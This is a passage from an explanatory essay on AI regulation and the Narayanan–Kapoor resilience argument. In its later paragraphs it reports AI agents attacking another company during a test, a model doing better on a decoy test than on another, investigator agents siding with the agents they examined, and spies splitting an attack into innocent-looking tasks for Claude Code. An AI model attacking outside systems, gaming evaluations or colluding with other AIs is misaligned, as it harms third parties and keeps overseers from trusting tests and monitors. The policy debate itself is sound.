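The Act's rules on models have applied since August 2025. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must test them, reduce any serious risks to society and report serious incidents. A voluntary code of practice, which helps developers show that they comply, lists four such risks: chemical, biological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. European regulators have therefore already taken some account of the hazard claim.

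It is less clear that either set of rules would have prevented something like the Hugging Face attack. Nobody was using the agents for a banned or high-risk purpose. Most of them ran on an unreleased research model, and the Act generally exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market. A rule for this sort of danger would have to cover what developers do with their models in-house.

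Illinois deals with users and developers separately. Senate Bill 315 addresses developers of the most advanced models. An amendment to the state's Human Rights Act, in force since January 2026, bars employers from using AI in ways that discriminate when they hire, promote or dismiss people. Employers can violate the amendment even when the model works perfectly, and their compliance would not rule out dangers from the model itself.

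### Strengthening the target

Narayanan and Kapoor make the main case against focusing on models. They want governments to build resilience, which means preparing society to absorb shocks from any source and limit the damage. They think regulators are right to focus on how people use AI, with exceptions such as requiring developers to be open about their systems.

Narayanan and Kapoor begin their argument about misuse by pointing out that a model can't tell how its output will be used. A persuasive email, for example, might be honest advertising, or it might be phishing, which tricks people into giving away their passwords. The words could be the same in both cases, and only the sender knows the plan. If a model refuses every such request, it will annoy honest users, but if it doesn't, it will help some criminals. Email filters and browser warnings avoid this problem because they work no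 matter who wrote the message. The spies who divided their attack into innocent-looking tasks for Claude Code are a good example of how users can hide a harmful purpose from a model.

They expect the same defences to protect us if an AI system is misaligned. They call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that we don't yet know whether the true risk is zero but could learn more through research. They compare it to an asteroid that astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2 per cent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, until further measurements settled the question. They also think businesses would notice a badly misaligned system early. If a robot sent to buy paperclips as fast as possible ignored traffic laws or tried to steal the paperclips, its owners would shut it down long before anyone trusted it with something important.

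"AI as Normal Technology" is more concerned with inequality, mass surveillance and the concentration of power, which it attributes to people and organisations using AI for their own ends. This is very close to the social-flaw claim. The concern about concentrated power is also why the paper opposes "nonproliferation", or limiting how many people and companies can have powerful AI. It argues that such limits would give more power to the few companies allowed to build it and leave society badly prepared if somebody stole a model or found a cheap way to train one.

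In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan cite as a precedent programs that find weaknesses in software far faster than people can. These have been free to download for years, and they mostly ended up helping defenders, who know their own systems best. Kapoor and Narayanan still accept that schools, hospitals and power grids are at real risk from AI-assisted attacks. They think restricting the most advanced models might help, but only for a few months, because freely available models are not far behind. They also admit that resilience needs many public bodies to cooperate and spend money, which the American government has been bad at.

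The essay *AI is Not Normal Technology* calls it "deeply wrong" to see AI as just a new tool that people can control without technical breakthroughs. Gradual social change at first wouldn't show that AI will keep behaving like earlier technologies. The essay accepts that some of Narayanan and Kapoor's policies may be correct, but for the opposite reason. It argues that AI is so unusual that defenders must not fall behind.

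People who expect misalignment can now also point to the incidents of 2026. Narayanan and Kapoor assume that dangerous systems will fail first where little is at stake. OpenAI's agents did fail in a test, but during that test they attacked another company. GPT-6 Astra then did very well on OpenAI's decoy test and worse on a different one, so an employer may learn less from a system passing an early test than Narayanan and Kapoor hope. They could fairly reply that OpenAI did stop and change its methods, and that stronger defences at Hugging Face would have helped against any attacker. The two sides mainly disagree about whether early failures will stay small enough for people to learn from them.

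Resilience also depends on AI. Narayanan and Kapoor want defenders to use AI to find weaknesses and detect attacks. But the agents that helped METR investigate the Hugging Face attack often sided with the agents they were reading about. If a hospital's security agent shares a fault with the agent it is guarding against, the hospital is much less protected than its staff think. So even a country that relies mainly on resilience still needs someone to test the models.

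Many measures would help whichever side is right, including early-warning systems, protection for whistleblowers and better security for hospitals. The two sides disagree most over open models, which anyone can download and run. Narayanan and Kapoor cautiously favour open models because these spread power and help defenders. The two also want governments to be ready to change course if AI develops differently from what they expect, but a government can't recall a model that thousands of people have already copied.
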